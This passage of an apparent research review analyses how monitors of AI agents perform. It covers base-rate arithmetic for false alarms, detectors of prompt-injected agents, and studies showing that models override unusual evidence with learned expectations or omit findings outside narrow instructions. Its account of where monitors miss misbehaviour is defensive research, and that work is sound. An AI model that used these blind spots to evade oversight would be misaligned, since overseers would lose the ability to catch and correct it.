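This is Bayes' rule applied to an alert. The ratio of true to false alerts is easier to reason about:

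true alerts / false alerts = [p / (1 − p)] × [H / F]

The prevalence p depends on the traffic, so the monitor's designer can change only the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F. If one transcript in 10,000 is bad, H must be about 10,000 times as large as F for half of the alerts to be true. H can't exceed 1, so F has to be about 1 in 10,000 or lower. Raising H helps much less than lowering F, since going from 50% to 100% only doubles H/F.

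People often judge an alert by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare the target is, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) gives the example of a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

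### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Axelsson was writing about intrusion detection systems, which scan computer logs for signs of a break-in. He imagined a small installation of a few tens of workstations that together produce 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion.

With a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of alarms would be real if the system caught every intrusion, and 58% would be real if it caught a more realistic 70% of them. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real even if the system caught every intrusion. If a day's records are grouped into 100,000 events of ten records each, that higher rate would produce about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate, rather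 than the ability to recognise intrusions, limits how useful such a system can be.

The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compared this requirement with published test results. Several systems had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, and some of those still caught fewer than 70% of intrusions. The systems that flagged whatever looked unusual did worst. Some that matched known attack patterns came close to the requirement, but in the largest evaluation, detection rates fell sharply for attacks that were new to the systems.

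The weakest part of the argument is the assumed number of intrusions, which Axelsson calls subjective. But his conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. If intrusions were ten times as common, the acceptable false alarm rate would be ten times as high, which is still only 1 in 10,000.

### A worked example with transcripts

If 10 of 100,000 transcripts are bad, a monitor with a 90% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate would raise 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Anthropic's reviewers read 50 transcripts a week, so at that pace it would take about 20 weeks to read all the flagged transcripts.

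The developer can shorten the queue by raising the threshold. The table shows the result under the standard signal detection model. The monitor's sensitivity (d′) is about 3.6 in every row.

| False alarm rate | Hit rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 9.0 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 70% | 7.0 | 100 | 6.5% |
| 0.01% | 46% | 4.6 | 10 | 31% |
| 0.001% | 26% | 2.6 | 1 | 72% |

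At a false alarm rate of 0.01%, reviewers have about 15 alerts to read, but the monitor misses more than half of the bad transcripts. The monitor separates bad transcripts from good ones well, since its d′ of 3.6 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.995. Its scores haven't changed, so these misses come from the threshold alone, though they look like a prevalence effect. To tell threshold misses from a prevalence effect, someone would have to look at the scores of the missed transcripts.

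Raising the threshold to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.01% spares reviewers about 990 false alerts but also loses 4.4 true ones. The higher threshold is better only if catching one more bad transcript is worth less than the effort of reading about 220 harmless ones. For serious sabotage, that effort seems worthwhile. The ideal criterion depends on the same trade-off, but in practice the number of available reviewers may determine the threshold.

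A better monitor would avoid the dilemma, but it would need a d′ of 5.0 to keep a 90% hit rate at a false alarm rate of 0.01%. Another option is to have a second monitor, with the original 90% hit rate and 1% false alarm rate, read only the transcripts the first one flags. If the two monitors' errors were independent, the pair would catch 81% of bad transcripts at a false alarm rate of 0.01%. Two language models reading the same transcript probably make many of the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

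The table also relies on the normal curve far out in its tail, where real scores may not follow it. Some harmless transcripts, such as records of authorised security tests, can look as bad as real attacks. If more than 1 in 10,000 transcripts are like that, raising the threshold to reach a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would lose even more hits than the table shows.

Frequent checking makes false alarms more common still. A monitor that judges each action separately gets many chances to raise one during a single transcript. If each of n checks has a false alarm rate F and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

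1 − (1 − F)ⁿ

Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a 5% false alarm rate per check becomes a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten checks if errors are independent. If errors tend to occur together, the chance is lower, but it can't fall below the rate for a single check. For an agent that takes 100 actions, a false alarm rate of 0.01% per transcript requires a rate of about one in a million per action, again if errors are independent.

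### Measurements on AI monitors

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to detectors of AI agents that follow instructions an attacker has planted in text they read, such as an email or a web page. One detector was a simple statistical model based on which tools an agent used and features such as the length of the record. On synthetic agent records, it had an AUROC of 0.879. At a threshold fixed on the training data, it caught 77% of hijacked sessions and flagged 19% of those that were not hijacked. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one, a precision of 7.6%. If 0.1% were hijacked, the precision would be 0.4%.

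Precision depended as much on the kind of harmless session as on prevalence. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", which are harmless sessions that are easy to mistake for hijacks. If 2% of sessions were hijacks, its precision would be 11.7% with only ordinary harmless sessions and 3.9% with only hard negatives. By the formula above, raising the prevalence from 1% to about 3% on the original mixture would make the same difference. A precision figure therefore means little unless the tester also describes the harmless sessions.

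Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a language model monitor whose prompt Meta has released. The model sees the user's request and the agent's actions, and judges whether the latest action pursues a goal the user didn't set. The team ran it with two models on recorded agent runs from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark. The models had nearly the same AUROC (0.930 for Llama 3.3 and 0.934 for Claude Sonnet 5.5) and similar hit rates (90% and 88%), but Llama flagged 17% of harmless runs and Claude flagged 4%. At 2% prevalence, that gives a precision of about 10% for Llama and 32% for Claude. The Claude figure is uncertain, with an interval from 20% to 59%, and Claude's precision on the synthetic records was only 5%.

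Gao also found that monitors that read a model's internal activity can rank cases well but miss many targets when the threshold is set for few false alarms. One monitor, which combined this activity with the visible text, had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of targets at a threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate. Another, which used internal activity alone and was tested on AgentDojo, had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt at the 5% setting. For this second monitor, a threshold meant to give 10% false alarms gave about 19% on new cases. Gao's plan required slightly more than 38 unsafe cases, so the result is a warning rather than a precise estimate.

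Language models that judge chatbot replies have the same problem. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) tested whether they could detect covert manipulation, such as hidden advertising or playing on a user's guilt, in a set of replies where about half contained it. Told to look for one specific kind, needless refusals on safety grounds, GPT-4.1 caught 99% of cases and had a false alarm rate of 24%. Its precision was 82%. With the same two rates, precision would fall to about 18% if only 5% of replies contained the problem.

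When judges were not told what kind of manipulation to look for, OpenAI's o3 missed 52% of cases and raised false alarms on 3% of clean replies, while Claude Opus 4 missed 2% and raised false alarms on 66%. Srivastav and colleagues present these as opposite weaknesses, though the models seem to have differed much more in how readily they reported manipulation than in how well they could tell it from clean text. Converting the rates gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8 for o3 and 1.6 for Claude, with criteria of about 0.97 and −1.23. The conversion is rough because the rates are averages over ten kinds of manipulation. If 1% of replies contained manipulation, about 14% of o3's flags and 1.5% of Claude's would be correct. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may well be more sensitive.

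*PreAct-Bench* (2026) gave monitors the harder job of predicting, from an agent's early, innocent-looking steps, whether it would go on to act unethically. The benchmark pairs ethical and unethical records of the same task, but the paper also recalculates precision for a prevalence of 8%, roughly the share of malicious requests in collections of real chatbot conversations. The paper acknowledges that this figure is only a stand-in for the rate at which models misbehave. For serious misbehaviour, 8% is surely far too high.

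| Monitor | F1 score, balanced test | Miss rate | Precision at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.84 | 14% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.82 | 31% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 0.73 | 32% | 45% |

Gemma's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate, was slightly higher than GPT-5.4's on the balanced test. But at 8% prevalence, about two-thirds of Gemma's flags would be false, while GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms. Reviewing GPT-5.4's flags would be much easier to staff, though GPT-5.4 missed more than twice as many unethical records as Gemma. No model in the comparison met the benchmark's fairly lenient standard of at most 25% misses and at least 70% precision.

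### What a balanced test hides

Tests split evenly between misbehaviour and harmless cases are convenient because they measure the hit rate and the false alarm rate equally well. But the precision measured in such a test is not a reliable forecast of precision in use. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of agent detectors. In those that mixed attacks or other anomalies with harmless cases, the anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. None of the eleven evaluations varied that share.

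Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, sort the common measures by whether they depend on prevalence. The hit rate and the false alarm rate don't, because each looks at only one class of case. The same is true of measures built from these two rates, including the AUROC and Youden's J, which is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. Precision, F1 and plain accuracy do depend on it. So do the area under the precision–recall curve and Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement. Applied to the monitor from the worked example, with its original threshold, some of these measures change dramatically:

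| Measure | 50% bad | 2% bad | 0.01% bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| False alarm rate | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Youden's J | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Precision | 99% | 65% | 0.9% |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 98.8% | 99.0% |

Accuracy rises even as the alerts become nearly worthless, because almost everything is harmless and the monitor rarely flags harmless things. A monitor that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate in the last column.

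Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by J, or equivalently by balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1)/2. This recommendation is sound for their purpose, which is to compare how often different models misbehave. The difference a judge measures between two models' rates is on average J times the true difference, so a higher J preserves more of it.

Maximising J is a poor way to set the threshold of a monitor that looks for rare events, because J gives one percentage point of hits the same weight as one percentage point of false alarms. In the worked example, a point of hits equals 0.1 bad transcripts, while a point of false alarms equals 1,000 harmless ones. The threshold with the highest J would catch 9.6 of the 10 bad transcripts and raise about 3,560 false alerts. Collot and colleagues themselves warn that a judge with a better score can have lower precision. A developer can use the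 hit rate and false alarm rate from a balanced test, but then has to combine them with a realistic prevalence and a judgement of how harmful each kind of error is.

A test also needs enough harmless cases to establish a very low false alarm rate. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among m harmless transcripts. The true false alarm rate can exceed a limit α only if all m scores happened to miss the top α of the distribution, which has a probability of at most (1 − α)ᵐ. Keeping that probability below 5% requires

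m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

Gao's formula requires 59 independent harmless cases to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. A 1% limit requires 299, and a 0.01% limit about 30,000. One of Gao's tests used only 23 to set the threshold, too few to guarantee even a 10% limit. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms in 1,000 harmless cases on PreAct-Bench, but its true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 0.3%. If one transcript in 10,000 were bad, that rate would produce more than 40 false alerts for every true one at GPT-5.4's hit rate.

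Live traffic contains plenty of harmless transcripts, so a developer can run a test of this size. Bad transcripts are much scarcer, which makes the hit rate harder to measure. Developers usually have to create their own, and these may be easier or harder to spot than ones that occur naturally.

Even the measures that don't depend on prevalence stay fixed only if the bad cases remain equally hard to recognise and the harmless ones equally easy to clear. Medical researchers have found that this condition often fails. According to Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, a test developed where a disease is common typically catches a smaller share of cases where it is rare, and raises fewer false alarms there. This is probably because the sick patients there have milder disease and the healthy ones have fewer confusing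 symptoms. If a monitor is tested on blatant sabotage and then used on ordinary office work, its detection and false alarm rates could fall in the same way, even if the model judged each transcript exactly as before.

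## Tests where the evidence contradicts what a model has learned to expect

Calculations about rare events start with an assumed hit rate for the monitor. But that rate may be lower for unusual events if the monitor's learned expectations override its input. Researchers have tested models for this fault mostly with pictures that contradict what the models have learned to expect.

### How training creates an expectation

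A vision language model answers questions about images. It combines a language model with an encoder that turns a picture into numbers the language model can use. Nearly every chicken in its training data has two legs, so a model that recognises a chicken and answers "two" when asked how many legs it has will almost always be right without counting. Training therefore does little to teach the model to count them.

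Relying on a prior was sensible for Bruner and Postman's students, who saw each card only briefly, but clear evidence should overwhelm even a strong prior. Suppose one hand in 1,000 has six fingers, and a sharp photograph favours six fingers by a million to one. By Bayes' rule, the odds are then 1,000 to 1 that the hand has six. A model that gives the evidence too little weight can be described by adding a weight w to the rule:

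log posterior odds = log prior odds + w × log likelihood ratio

With w = 1, this is Bayes' rule, and the probability of six fingers is 99.9%. With w = 0.4, the probability falls to 20%, so the model answers "five" even though the picture is clear.

### Altered animals, logos and flags

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, for instance by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or a third leg to a bird. They then asked neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal had. Five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers were the ones that common knowledge would suggest.

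That average covers seven kinds of image, and optical illusions pull it up. The models scored 51% on those, but the questions were yes-or-no, so guessing would score about 50%. They averaged 11% on the other six kinds, including only 2% on animals with an extra leg. Some of the tasks were also hard for reasons other than expectation. For example, a Go board has 19 lines in each direction, and a model could easily miscount them even if it didn't expect a particular number.

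Vo's team drew grids in which the number of shapes per cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell, and asked models about that cell. The team had invented the patterns, so the models couldn't have memorised them, and the expectation came from the picture itself. Accuracy was 22%, and 56% of the wrong answers fitted the surrounding pattern. This is the task most like reading a transcript, where a long run of routine steps might create a similar expectation about the next one.

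Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) built 554 matched pairs of images for *CounterCount* to separate the effect of expectation from that of difficulty. For each pair, they generated an ordinary picture and then changed the number of one feature, such as by giving a rabbit four ears, while keeping the viewpoint, lighting and background the same. They kept most counts small and checked by hand that the changed part was in plain view. The two images in a pair therefore differ little except in whether the correct count is the usual one. People found both versions easy. The majority answer of 25 people was right for 98.9% of the ordinary images and 97.5% of the altered ones, though a majority vote hides individual mistakes.

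Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 from 2026, averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. When the models were wrong about an altered image, they chose the usual count 77% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers out of four would have produced the usual count about a third of the time. Sonnet 5 was the most accurate model on ordinary images, at 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones, lower than some smaller models.

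The models had more trouble noticing missing parts than added ones. When the altered animal or object had fewer parts than usual, they gave the usual count 64% to 67% of the time, compared with 22% to 36% when it had more. In an agent's transcript, the equivalent of a missing part would be a safety check that the agent never ran.

Alzahrani's team switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning for the main test. Switching it on in four models raised accuracy on altered images by 3.8 points. Telling all the models that some images were altered, and that they should count only what they saw, raised accuracy on these images by 4.3 points, to 53.8%.

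### Unusual anatomy

*6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) uses real medical images, which avoids the objection that a model is right to distrust a picture of something that doesn't exist, such as a rabbit with four ears. Its benchmark, AdversarialAnatomyBench, matches 100 images of rare but natural anatomy with 100 ordinary ones. It covers seven types of image, including X-rays, ultrasound scans and photographs. Its 34 questions, such as how many fingers a hand has or which side of the body the tip of the heart is on, require little medical knowledge.

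The 25 models averaged 71% on typical anatomy and 28% on atypical anatomy. Three medical students with little radiology experience scored 91% on typical anatomy and 83% on atypical anatomy in the same test.

| | Typical images correct | Atypical images correct | Atypical images given the typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91% | 83% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 44% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 40% | 50% |
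| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 26% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 25% | 71% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly matched the students on typical anatomy but was among the weaker models on atypical anatomy. Depending on the model, 41% to 95% of errors on atypical images matched the typical answer. When a patient's kidneys had fused into one, models reported two separate kidneys 96% of the time. When a hand or foot had extra digits, they answered "five" 74% of the time. The students made far fewer mistakes, but by the figures in the table, about 69% of their mistakes on atypical images also gave the typical answer.

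Mayer's team then tried several remedies:

- **Larger models.** Within one family, Qwen3-VL, growth from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters raised accuracy on typical images from 71% to 78%. On atypical images it went from 25.0% to 25.9%.
- **Warnings.** A prompt saying that the image might show a rare case improved accuracy on atypical images by 4 to 14 points in seven of eight models and reduced it by 6 in the other.
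- **More reasoning.** GPT-5 got 43% of atypical images right at low effort and 43% at high effort. Two other leading models changed by no more than 4 points.
- **Permission to be unsure.** Leading models used this option on only 2.5% of atypical images, so they gave little sign of noticing a conflict.

The largest change came from reversing the expectation. The team told three models that the image probably showed atypical anatomy, suggested a specific atypical answer, and asked them to give a different answer only if they had direct visual evidence for it. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 44% to 95% on atypical images but fell from 80% to 42% on typical ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy changed almost as much, and Llama 4 Maverick's changed much less.

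The suggested answer was correct for atypical images, so the 95% doesn't mean that GPT-5 had learned to spot rare anatomy. Mayer and colleagues conclude that the prior in the prompt largely governs the answers, which is a little too strong for GPT-5. It gave the suggested answer 95% of the time when that answer was true and at most 58% of the time when it was false, so the image still affected its answers. But an expectation stated in one sentence of a prompt can clearly compete with one that a model has acquired over its whole training.

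### Overlooked or never seen?

Someone who can't make out a detail will sensibly guess the usual answer. A model with a poor image encoder would do the same, and its errors would match the usual answer as often as those of a model that encoded the detail but didn't use it. To tell the two apart, researchers must either change the expectation without changing the detail or examine the model's internals.

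When Vo and colleagues removed the background from their altered pictures, accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, and the share of answers that matched common knowledge fell from 76% to 35%. Removing the background added no detail to the stripes or legs, so the models must have been able to see more than their first answers suggested. The team also trained a probe on the output of image encoders, and it recovered the number of an animal's legs with 95% accuracy. This shows that encoders can preserve the information, but it doesn't prove that commercial models such as Gemini and o3 had it, because outsiders can't probe them in this way.

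In CounterCount, the equivalent effects were much smaller. When Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, making the animal or object harder to recognise, accuracy on altered images rose by 4.3 points. They also measured attention, the weight a model gives each part of its input when producing an answer. Two models gave the parts to be counted 35% and 20% more attention before correct answers than before wrong ones. Artificially increasing that attention raised accuracy by 3.3 points across 14 models, even with the best of 12 settings chosen for each. This supports the team's conclusion that models underuse evidence they have, but the gain closes less than a tenth of the 42-point gap.

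The anatomy images give more reason to suspect the encoder. Mayer's team asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL 235B to draw a box around every finger, kidney or other structure in question. Gemini drew the right number of boxes for only 10% of atypical images, and Qwen for only 18%. In two smaller models, the encoder's summary of an atypical image was often very close to its summary of a typical one. However, the team averaged over the whole picture to get these summaries, which can hide a small local difference. They think the encoder and the language model probably both contribute to the errors.

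### Where newer models stand

The anatomy results come from 2025 models and don't describe the best models of late 2026. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 newer models on 544 questions that people find easy. They kept only questions that at least one model from the first half of 2026 or shortly after had failed. The five best models now answer 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, with GPT-6.2 Astra at the top. Individual people scored 91% on the quarter of the questions the team gave them.

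Most of the remaining errors seem to come from misreading the image. Another model sorted the wrong answers by cause and attributed 73% to visual perception, mainly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Many of the wrong answers were close to correct. One question asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and there is no usual number that a model could give instead of counting. Extra reasoning hardly helps with vision questions. Kelly's team measured how often a model answered all four versions of a question correctly in four tries each. When they reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, this rate fell by 42 points in mathematics and symbol tasks but by only 3 in vision.

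*HumanSightBench* (2026) also points to limits in perception itself. Before the comparison included GPT-6 Astra, all eight models in it failed the same 16% of items in each of three runs.

In 8% of the wrong answers in Kelly's test, the model answered the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise. For example, it gave the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. These cases make up less than 1% of all the answers, but few of the questions have a familiar version, so the rate could be much higher on those that do. People make this error too. When one question asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people who answered named a real treaty.

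So expectation appears to cause a small share of the mistakes that newer models make on simple questions. It is less certain whether these models now do as well on unusual cases as on usual ones, because Humanity's First Exam doesn't include matched pairs of the two. In CounterCount, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5 still did much worse on unusual cases, though with reasoning switched off.

### The same error in text

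A monitor could replace an unusual word or detail with the one it expects, even though it receives text directly and so can't misread a blurred letter. Systems that transcribe images of documents make this kind of error.

*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) tested such systems on 175 pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship. Historians and human rights investigators need these documents exactly as they were typed, and the prompt told the models to preserve spelling and not to invent missing text. Several models silently corrected typing errors anyway, but inconsistently. Qwen 3.6 corrected "avejas", a misspelling of the Spanish word for bees, but kept "permamentes", a misspelling of "permanent". DocTR, a conventional text recognition program, didn't appear to correct spelling.

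Character error rate, the standard measure of quality, barely reflects silent corrections because each one changes only a letter or two, so Qwen's median rate was 1.7% despite them, against 5.7% for DocTR. In an agent's transcript, however, a single letter can determine whether a command deletes a temporary folder or someone's work. Gardella's team described examples of silent corrections but didn't count them, so their frequency is unknown.

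The text a model expects is not always the modern or correct one. Levchenko (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR*, had 12 models transcribe eighteenth-century Russian books. The models often inserted older letters that Peter the Great's reforms had already removed from such books, rather than modernising the spelling. GPT-4o did this in 59% of files, apparently because it had learned what old Russian text should look like and applied that to the page. The prompts may have contributed, since they included the books' century and an instruction to use the original spelling.

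Both studies start from images. The closest evidence for monitors comes from safety judges, language models that read a message and decide whether it is safe. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges a written definition of "unsafe" and then changed it. One new definition counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another counted even neutral information about a sensitive subject as unsafe. On a set of prompts in four languages, the new definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed about 5%. Leaving out the definition made almost no difference to their accuracy under the original policy, which suggests that they were mostly applying a standard learned in training.

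Alloula's team tested whether the judges simply found the new rules hard to follow. They kept the rules but removed every mention of safety, asking the judges to sort messages into category 1 and category 2. The judges then changed their verdicts more than twice as often as they had with the safety wording. They could apply the rules under neutral labels, and the word "unsafe" seems to have made them fall back on the standard they had learned.

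New facts influenced the judges mainly on subjects they had learned little about. Explaining the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score by 0.06 on messages that used slang or mentioned events from after July 2024. Explanations gave no consistent benefit on messages in the four other languages, where the judges could already interpret most of the regional terms. Judges were also more likely to change a verdict when the message contained rare words.

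This resistance has advantages. Irrelevant explanations barely affected the judges' accuracy, and a judge that still rates self-harm as unsafe after being told it is safe may be working as its developer intended. But if a company's rules forbid something most people consider harmless, such as an agent emailing a customer without approval, a monitor given those rules could read the transcript correctly and still not flag the email. That failure would come from a prior about what counts as misbehaviour, which is different from a prior that leads a model to misreport what happened.

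### From counting legs to reading transcripts

None of these experiments used an agent's transcript, and the differences could make errors either more or less common when a monitor reads one. Most of the simple errors in newer models come from misperceiving images, which isn't a problem with text. A monitor reading text can also quote the exact command or log line on which its judgement rests. For both reasons, the large gaps in the picture tests probably overstate how often a current monitor would misreport a plain fact in a transcript.

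On the other hand, the questions in the picture tests were directly about the unusual detail. A model asked to count a bird's legs has been told where to look, even if it answers "two". A monitor may have to find one odd step among hundreds without being told which step to examine, and its instructions may direct it to other parts of the record.

Mayer and colleagues ran a test closer to this open-ended search. They asked ten models whether each image showed anything atypical, and had them justify each "yes". Most of the models called the majority of images atypical, including the typical ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the best justifications, but it named the relevant abnormality in only 34% of the atypical images it flagged. Some of the "typical" images may have contained other abnormalities, so a few of the apparent false alarms may have been correct. Still, counting only the flags would have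 made the models look very good at finding rare anatomy. A test of a monitor should also check that it flags a transcript for the right reason.

Monitors also differ from the models in most of these tests because developers tell them to be suspicious, which should make them less likely to assume that all is well. The warnings in the anatomy and counting tests helped, but only modestly. For 70 of the anatomy images, Mayer's team pushed more strongly towards caution by replacing the factual question with a medical decision, such as whether to order a routine scan or refer a pregnant woman for genetic counselling. The cautious choice was right for atypical anatomy and wrong for typical anatomy. GPT-5 got 89% of the atypical cases right but only 23% of the typical ones.

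If the cautious choice counts as a "yes", those rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.5 and a criterion of about −1.0. GPT-5 had become very ready to choose the cautious option but barely distinguished the two kinds of anatomy. Some models made up findings to justify that option. The test was small, and the team warns that its results depend heavily on the wording. But it suggests that telling a monitor to expect misbehaviour could replace one expectation with another, and that the monitor would then miss fewer real cases only because it flags more of everything.

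## Tests where the instructions or surrounding cues shape what a model reports

A monitor's prompt sets how suspicious the monitor is and defines what is worth reporting. It often also includes someone else's view of the case, such as the verdict of an earlier check or the agent's own account of how careful it was. Researchers have tested how these definitions and views affect what a model reports by changing only the words around the material under review.

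### Dangerous findings that nobody asked about

*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested four models on 64 written radiology scenarios. Each scenario combined a lung nodule with an unrelated dangerous finding, such as a tension pneumothorax (a collapsed lung that can kill quickly). Every model read each scenario under three different instructions. The open instruction asked for all clinically significant findings, the focused one asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, and the exclusive one told the model to report only the nodule and mention nothing else. Two language models judged whether each answer mentioned the dangerous finding.

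| Dangerous finding reported | Open | Focused | Exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 100% | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | about 100% | 9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 100% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 100% | 53% | 0% |

The judges read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer, so they may have missed warnings that came late. When Shin repeated the focused test three weeks later with judges who read whole answers, the two GPT models still reported the finding in only about 20% of scenarios. The models completed the requested nodule work-up 91% of the time.

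The size of the effect depended on how striking the danger was and how much the model wrote. In 36 driving scenarios with hazards such as a child entering the road, models given the focused instruction mentioned the hazard they hadn't been asked about 58% to 97% of the time. In another test, models asked a single narrow question about the nodule gave very short answers that almost never mentioned the other finding. When asked three questions about the nodule, Haiku gave longer answers and mentioned the other finding 88% of the time, while the GPT models still never did.

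Shin also adapted the gorilla experiment by pasting a yellow star or a faint disc onto chest images and asking the models to count pairs of ribs. GPT-4o reported the star in 96% of images when asked to describe everything, but in none when counting ribs. Sonnet's rate fell from 88% to 54%. On 11 images with nothing pasted in, no model falsely reported an object while counting ribs, but when asked to describe everything, Sonnet did so on 18% and GPT-4o on 36%.

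These rates can roughly separate Sonnet's sensitivity from its criterion. Its sensitivity (d′) was 2.09 under the open instruction and comes to about 2.0 for the counting task, while its criterion rose from about −0.2 to 0.7. Counting ribs seems to have made Sonnet less ready to mention an object without making it worse at telling whether one was there. Eleven images are too few for a precise estimate, and d′ can't be compared for the GPT models because they reported no objects while counting.

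Three larger models read 24 of the radiology scenarios. Under the narrow instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the dangerous finding at most 9% of the time, and GPT-5 never reported it. However, GPT-5 often used its whole output allowance on reasoning and returned nothing, so its results cover only 9 scenarios for the focused instruction and 21 for the exclusive one. Claude Opus 4.8 reported the dangerous finding 83% to 96% of the time. It did so in 96% of scenarios even when Shin forbade safety caveats and anything beyond the finding it was asked about, and told it that including either would count as failure.

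GPT-4o did no better than its smaller version, so size doesn't explain these differences. Shin suggests that companies differ in how much weight their training gives to following instructions and to reporting dangers, but outsiders can't check this. All seven models are older than the strongest models of late 2026, and Opus 4.8 shows that the omission isn't inevitable.

### Were the models just following instructions?

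Shin argues that following instructions causes the blindness, and so isn't a rival explanation for why a model told to discuss a nodule leaves out another finding. Shin compares this to the gorilla film, whose viewers miss the gorilla because they were told to count passes. Shin also measured the gap only on scenarios where the same model had reported the finding under the open instruction, which rules out plain inability.

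The reply is convincing for the focused instruction. A request for a detailed work-up of a nodule doesn't forbid a warning about a collapsed lung, and a radiologist who noticed one would surely add it. The reply is not convincing for the exclusive instruction, because a model that was told to mention nothing else may simply be following the instruction. Viewers of the film, by contrast, aren't told to keep quiet about gorillas, so their silence is some evidence that they didn't notice one.

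The test therefore shows that a narrower request can remove reports a model would otherwise make, but not whether the model registered the danger and left it out or never treated it as important. A follow-up question wouldn't resolve this, because the model can reread the scenario, whereas a viewer can't rewatch the film. Opus 4.8 clearly registered the finding, since it wrote that it could not "ethically ignore" it. For the models that didn't report the danger, someone would have to examine internal activity, as Laubrock did with models judging authorship.

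### A monitor with a fixed list

A monitor that notices misbehaviour but doesn't report it looks the same to its operator as one that misses it. If a monitor's instructions list stealing credentials and disabling logs, and an agent instead deletes a colleague's files, Shin's results suggest that some models would complete the checklist competently without mentioning the deletion. The risk is greatest when the output format has room only for the listed items, because the format then works like the exclusive instruction. A test containing only listed misbehaviours would not reveal the problem.

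Without the list, though, models can overlook missing information. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), language models judged reports, some of which left out a finding. When asked for a free-form verdict, the judges passed 75% to 100% of the incomplete reports, depending on the model. Six hand-written checks caught every flaw and still passed about 96% of the correct reports. Models evidently treat a request for an overall verdict differently from a request to list everything that is wrong or missing.

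Longer lists of checks also produce more false alarms, because each added check is another chance to fail a correct report. In the same study, a set of machine-written checks passed at most 4% of correct reports, mostly because the checks required content that the reports were not supposed to contain.

A developer can instead keep the list and add an open question. Shin tested a version of this on 24 scenarios. GPT-4o mini's report on the nodule never mentioned the dangerous finding. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked the report against the original scenario for any omitted critical finding, and it restored the missing one in all 24.

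With only 24 scenarios, the critic's true miss rate could still be as high as 12%. The open question alone may also explain the critic's result, since every model in the main test reported nearly every finding when asked openly. The experiment shows that somebody has to ask the broad question, but not that it has to be a separate model.

The critic's false alarms are a bigger obstacle for monitoring. It raised an alert on 3 of 24 scenarios that contained no dangerous finding. It flagged the report's classification of the nodule in one and missing statements that something was normal or stable in the other two, but did not invent an emergency in any of them. Even so, the same rate on agent transcripts would produce about 12,500 false alerts per 100,000 harmless transcripts, more than twelve times as many as the monitor in the earlier worked example. An open-ended reviewer would therefore need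 to grade how serious its findings are, or read only a sample of transcripts.

### Hints about the author and earlier verdicts

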